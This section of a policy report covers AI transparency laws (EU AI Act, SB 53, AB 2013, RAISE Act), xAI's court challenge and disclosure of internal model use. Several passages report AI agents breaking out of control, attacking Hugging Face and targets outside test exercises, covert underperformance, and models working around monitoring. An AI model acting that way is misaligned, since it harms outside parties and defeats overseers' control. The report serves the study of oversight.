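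### Secrecy from the public and secrecy from auditors

The best argument for secrecy combines several of these reasons. A developer that publishes a fact gives it to everyone at once and can't take it back. Customers can judge a product by using it, so rivals gain the most from a full technical description. Some of them have copied models before and may remove the safeguards. Facts that seem harmless can be combined, as Google said, and nobody can foresee every combination. If disclosure caused the most careful developers to lose their lead, the most capable models might come from less careful ones.

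This is a strong argument for keeping recent training methods from the public. It is a weaker argument for withholding a model's energy use or the conditions of a benchmark test. It also assumes that the companies with secrets to protect are the careful ones, which outsiders can't judge without information.

Critics reply that a company can withhold information from its rivals and still share it with some outsiders. ARI accepts that developers need to protect their intellectual property, but argues that the current level of secrecy "makes meaningful oversight impossible", because researchers, journalists and oversight bodies can't verify what companies say. A regulator or an auditor bound by confidentiality could inspect the training data, repeat a test or read the hidden reasoning, and then publish only a conclusion. Apollo had access to Astra's reasoning for only two days, but this shows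 that a company can allow such an inspection even of material it wants to protect from copyists.

Sharing details confidentially with auditors works well against concerns about competition, misuse and leaked test questions, because those dangers come from wide publication. But every additional person with access could leak something, and a small developer may find an audit harder to afford than Google would. ARI raises a similar worry about rules that would punish smaller companies. Auditors would also have to be free of the limits on scope and publication that OpenAI sets for its embedded assessors.

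Confidential inspection is less useful when developers withhold data because of copyright. A developer worried about lawsuits wants to hide what is in its data from the authors who might sue, and they are the people who would need to know. An auditor could confirm that a dataset contains no pirated books. If it does contain some, the authors would benefit only if the auditor were allowed to tell them.

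## What the law requires developers to disclose

Governments have begun to require some of the disclosures that developers avoid. Like the confidential audits that critics propose, these laws often send the sensitive facts to officials and give the public a summary. Four laws matter most for language models:

| Law | Whom it covers | Status in December 2026 | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Developers that offer such a model in the EU, wherever they are based | Applies since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
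| California's SB 53 | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model; the heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| California's AB 2013 | Anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in the state | In force since January 1, 2026; xAI is challenging it in court | None of its own |
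| New York's RAISE Act | Almost the same developers as SB 53 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Illinois has also enacted a law on the most capable models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report. None of the four laws in the table requires a developer to publish the architecture or size of a closed model.

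### Documents for European officials and customers

The EU AI Act calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models". Article 53 requires their developers to write technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request. An annex lists the minimum contents, including the architecture, the number of parameters, the training methods, the origin of the data, the computation used and the known or estimated energy consumption. OpenAI left most of this information out of its GPT-4 report.

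Developers must also give a shorter set of documents to companies that build the model into their own products. These documents must cover the architecture and number of parameters too, so a European software company may be entitled to facts about a closed model that its customers can't get. But this duty is subject to trade secret protection, which gives a developer grounds to provide very little. Officials must keep any trade secrets they receive confidential.

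Open-source models are exempt from both sets of documents unless they pose what the Act calls "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. To qualify for the exemption, a developer has to publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. Of all the provisions in the four laws, this condition comes closest to requiring a public description of architecture, but it doesn't apply to companies that keep their models closed.

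The public gets a summary of the training data. Developers use the Commission's template to give the approximate size of the dataset, the names of large public datasets, the web domains that supplied the most text, and whether they used licensed, user or synthetic data. They have to say whether they bought licences from copyright holders, but not from which ones. A newspaper can look for its website in the list of domains, but a novelist will learn much less about whether a large collection of texts included their book.

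### Five summaries of training data

A study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), tested whether developers were meeting this duty. The researchers graded five summaries, mostly from open-source developers, using a framework they built from earlier work on quality management in software development. The summary for Microsoft's Phi failed. The other four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and for Apertus, a model from the Swiss AI project whose summary got the top grade throughout.

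As of March 2026, the researchers had found no summaries from the leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. Some companies had published a paragraph or two about training data in other documents, far less than the template requires.

Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small teams can write a good summary, well-funded companies can too. This is a strong reply to any complaint about the cost of the work, but not to the companies' other worries, because the developers of SmolLM and Apertus have less to fear from rivals learning what is in their data. Five summaries are also too few to support firm conclusions about developers in general.

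Developers have until August 2027 to publish a summary for a model that was on the EU market before August 2, 2025, so not every missing summary broke the law. The later deadline doesn't cover GPT-5, which OpenAI released five days after that date. Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that companies were taking advantage of the year in which the duty applied but the Commission couldn't enforce it. That year is now over, and Anthropic, for example, has published a standardised summary for Claude Opus 5.

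Many large developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with these rules. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher than other companies in the 2025 Transparency Index. However, most of the difference came from topics such as usage policies, which companies disclosed fairly often anyway. The scores also predate any enforcement.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

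California's SB 53 focuses on severe risks. AGORA's archive of AI legislation includes the text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. That is more than 300 times the estimate for GPT-3. A "large frontier developer" is a developer of such a model with annual revenue above $500 million.

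Any frontier developer must publish a report by the day it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. It can put all of this in a system card.

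The deadline may be the most useful part for customers. Google released Gemini 2.5 before publishing the model's documents, and doing the same now with a model above the threshold would break the law.

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. SB 53 therefore does not require developers to publish how often a model invents facts, how it scored on a coding benchmark or what data it was trained on.

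Large developers must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must review it every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Justifying each redaction is better than giving a blanket statement about proprietary information, as Anthropic did for 27 indicators in the Transparency Index. But the rule applies only to documents that the law requires, so a company need not justify leaving out information it isn't required to publish, such as a parameter count.

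Outsiders can't easily tell which models SB 53 covers, because coverage depends on the amount of computation used in training. Only IBM and Writer disclosed that amount in the 2025 index, and their models are small. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and must consider whether people outside the company can verify them. A start-up below the revenue threshold must still publish the short report, but SB 53 sets penalties only for large developers.

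*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea behind SB 53. Because companies have most of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check what they say. The checking is the much less developed part. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors but doesn't require an audit, and Singer and colleagues think California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

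New York's law will be very similar to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On March 27, 2026, she signed an amendment that brought the act closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

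The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies SB 53's definitions, the contents of its reports and its rules on redaction almost word for word. The main differences are these:

- A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. In California it only has to describe the developer's approach.
- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.
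- A large developer must file a statement with the state that names its owners. A privately held company has to list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, and those who held one in the previous five years.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can consider further reporting or publication requirements.

The office's power to add requirements could matter most in the long run, because the office could ask for facts that the legislature left out. The office would have to find that the added requirements served safety and transparency.

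### California's training-data law and xAI's challenge

AB 2013 covers many more developers than SB 53. It has no computation or revenue threshold and no general exemption for open-weight models. A company that does substantial further training on someone else's model and offers it to Californians counts as a developer. The law applies to systems released since January 2022, even those no longer in regular use, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. It exempts systems used solely for security or for operating aircraft, and national security systems available only to federal bodies.

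Developers have to post a "high-level summary" on their websites that covers 12 topics. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, goes through them. They include:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- the number of data points, for which ranges and estimates are acceptable in some cases
- whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information
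- when the developer collected the data, and whether it is still collecting
- whether it used synthetic data

The law has no penalty of its own. According to a legislative analysis, the state would likely enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, a general consumer-protection statute. The state's Justice Department has asked for money to do so.

OpenAI and xAI have both posted summaries of their training data, but they disclose little. OpenAI's summary covers its systems together and lists much the same broad categories as its GPT-5 system card, plus synthetic data. It also says the company began collecting data around 2018. xAI's summary lists broad categories too. An illustrator couldn't tell from either summary whether a particular drawing was used in training, and AB 2013 doesn't expressly require a list of individual works.

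xAI sued anyway, in December 2025. It argues that California is forcing it to speak about how it builds Grok, in breach of the First Amendment, that the law is too vague, and that forcing it to reveal trade secrets would take its property without compensation. It also says that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals which data to collect.

California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, and that helping consumers compare models "is classic commercial speech" (quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). This matters because US courts give governments more freedom to require facts in commercial speech than to compel other kinds of speech. The state also says xAI hasn't identified a specific trade secret that it would have to publish.

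In March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and criticised xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on November 18. The court had not published a decision by November 28, so developers still have to comply. Its decision will concern only whether xAI gets temporary relief, not whether the law is constitutional.

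At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. This is a difficult question for California, and the phrase "high-level summary" doesn't settle how much detail the law requires. OpenAI and xAI assume in their summaries that a few broad categories are enough, which would keep xAI's secrets safe but tell the public almost nothing. Requiring a detailed list of sources would benefit the public, but it might also help rivals, which would strengthen xAI's argument about trade secrets.

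Outside groups have supported the law in the appeal. The Knight Institute argued that courts should be lenient towards laws that give people accurate facts about products, according to its page *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). A group of AI researchers argued that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its data, because undisclosed data can conceal problems such as "benchmark contamination", according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). The researchers are right about the problem, but a high-level summary would rarely reveal contamination, because a dataset described as "public internet data" could contain thousands of test questions.

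Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports legal experts' concern that a broad ruling in this case for the company, now called SpaceXAI, might invalidate other disclosure rules across the country. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also require companies to publish statements about their products, so both would be easier to challenge if a court ruled that such statements are not commercial speech.

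### Which withheld facts the laws reach

The table compares the four laws on facts that developers often keep to themselves. "Officials" means that the public doesn't receive the information.

| Fact | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE Act | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and number of parameters | Officials, and companies that build on the model | No | No |
| Training computation and energy use | Officials | No | No |
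| Sources of training data | Public summary; more detail for officials | No | Public summary |
| Names of companies that licensed data to the developer | Not in the public summary | No | Arguably, as "sources or owners" |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | Not specifically | No | Not specifically |
| Results of tests for severe risks | Officials | Public summary from large developers | No |
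| Conditions of ordinary capability tests | Officials | No | No |
| Risks from models used inside the company | Officials, in part | Confidential summary from large developers | No |

A European official can ask for nearly everything that OpenAI stopped publishing in 2023, while a customer in California can expect summaries of training data and severe risks. The laws require the least disclosure about benchmark scores. A developer that includes a score in a launch announcement doesn't have to publish the scaffold, number of attempts or reasoning setting used to get it. Consumer-protection law can punish a company for a false claim about accuracy, but only after the company has made it.

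### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

SB 53 lets a large developer write its own rules but requires it to follow them. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes the dispute.

In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk and place it in one of three tiers for each. Each tier commits OpenAI to particular safeguards. The Midas Project then looked for the tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and found none.

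OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the newer framework explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

If the framework does promise a tier for every new model, this reply is incomplete. SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise, at launch, the assessments it carried out under its framework, along with their results. If OpenAI assigned the tiers, it should have published at least a summary of them. If it didn't assign them, it failed to comply with its own framework, which is also a violation. OpenAI's best defence is that it carried out the promised assessments in substance and reported them under other names. That defence works better for some of the risks than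 for others:

| Risk in the framework | Related results in Astra's system card | Does SB 53 count it as a catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Rated "Critical" | Yes, if a model attacks without meaningful human oversight |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Rated "High" for biology and chemistry | Yes |
| Loss of control | Many tests of rule-breaking and covert underperformance, but no overall rating | Yes |
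| Harmful manipulation | No corresponding section | Not by name |

For each of the first two risks, the card gives a rating and the reasons for it, so the missing tier may be little more than a missing label. Harmful manipulation isn't in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could argue that California can't enforce the company's promise on that subject.

OpenAI's failure to state Astra's risk tier for loss of control is its hardest omission to defend. The law names this risk, and the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for it. Astra's card contains plenty of relevant evidence, including AISI's finding that Astra attacked targets outside its exercise in 12% of one set of runs. Without a tier, though, readers can't tell which safeguards OpenAI had promised to apply.

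The fine would be small in any case. If each of the three releases counts as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million. A single maximum fine would be about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that qualifies as a large developer, with revenue of just over $500 million. The EU's maximum is at least 15 times as high as a share of revenue.

Two months later, on November 16, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it misled the public about its monitoring and the security of its testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

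According to the state, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents. The state says that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If so, even the Attorney General, who has legal powers, got less information than Wan and colleagues ask companies to publish about some other subjects in their index.

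SB 53's duty to report incidents may not have covered the Hugging Face attack. The law defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require death or bodily injury, and another requires harm on the scale of a catastrophe. An attack that only compromised computers would normally have to fit the fourth, which applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also happen outside a test designed to produce it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an agent broke out through a weak point without deceiving its developer, the incident might not qualify. The RAISE Act will use the same definitions, so it might not cover such an incident either, despite its shorter reporting deadline.

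In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Singer and colleagues also say California needs to make improvements, including better reporting of serious incidents.

### Models used inside the company

SB 53 requires developers to publish reports on the models they deploy. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to others for use, not when it uses the model itself or lets outsiders evaluate it. The required reports would therefore not have covered the experimental models involved in the Hugging Face attack. Likewise, OpenAI could publish 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unnamed model without having to publish a report on that model.

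Large developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI must explain in their public frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. From 2027 the office must publish an annual report on incidents, with details anonymised and combined. New York will receive similar summaries, and its first annual report is due in 2028.

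Employees are another possible source of information. SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to stop certain staff from reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the Attorney General or federal authorities. This covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, and neither law gives anyone a right to publish a trade secret.

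These rules give little detail about what a summary should contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, April 2026) makes a detailed proposal. It focuses on models that do "privileged" work, meaning work that shapes the company's own research or infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data or evaluating other models. This includes models that are also on sale, because a public model can be just as dangerous when it has access to its developer's training systems.

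| Category | Examples of what they want developers to disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Relation to public models; scores on benchmarks of AI research and coding; share of internal computation |
| Uses | Kinds of task; how long models work without human direction; share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews |
| Safeguards | Monitoring methods; attempts to defeat them; results of tests for misalignment |
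| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour |

Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changed significantly. A report tied to a product launch would not cover work that doesn't lead to a product, such as ongoing research or evaluations.

Charnock and colleagues accept that some of these facts are valuable to rivals. A company's allocation of computation could reveal its research strategy, and news of a large shift towards internal use might push competitors to speed up. They therefore propose giving the public high-level summaries, ratios instead of raw amounts, and some facts only after a delay. Regulators or outside assessors would get the rest under confidentiality agreements.

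This answer is convincing for most of the items. If a company disclosed the percentage of training changes that a human expert reviews, the public would learn a lot about how much it relies on its models to check themselves, and rivals would learn almost nothing about what the changes were. Developers have also shown that confidential access is possible. Anthropic let a METR researcher spend three weeks looking for weaknesses in some of its internal monitoring, and he found several. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment.

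The proposal is weaker on verification. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate its risks, but they think it would have little incentive to, because its reports leave a written record. Yet they also warn that honest reports could damage a developer's reputation or attract regulators, and that pressure to publish might discourage it from examining its own practices too closely. These are incentives to understate risks, and a written record deters that only if someone can later get the facts to check it against. California says OpenAI prevented such a check.

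They suggest four questions for companies that won't answer everything: which worrying behaviours the companies watch for and how they would respond, how internal models differ in ability from public ones, what safeguards are in place, and how much of the training process humans review. OpenAI partly answered the second question in October, when it released mathematics showing that its internal model was better at proofs than any model on sale. It released no comparable information about the model's ability to hack or deceive.

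### Statements to investors

Securities law is also starting to prompt disclosures about internal use. US investors can sue a company over false or misleading statements that matter to the value of their shares. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake if the statement is in the registration document it files before selling shares to the public. SB 53, by contrast, excuses a false statement about risk if it was reasonable and made in good faith.

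In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that the amount of code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. These figures gave investors a measure of how far the company depends on its own models. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had treated internal use mainly as a safety matter, and reported how rarely the model worked around restrictions.

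More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. Charnock and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic statement that its staff had experienced an average fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. The two figures cover different models and periods, but the gap between 4 and 45 suggests that much of the extra code adds less value than the code engineers previously wrote themselves.

Companies have to disclose facts that a reasonable investor would consider important, which won't include everything that customers or safety researchers want to know. For Anthropic, these facts probably include the share of its code that Claude writes and might include a serious loss of control over its agents, but they probably don't include the number of layers in Claude.
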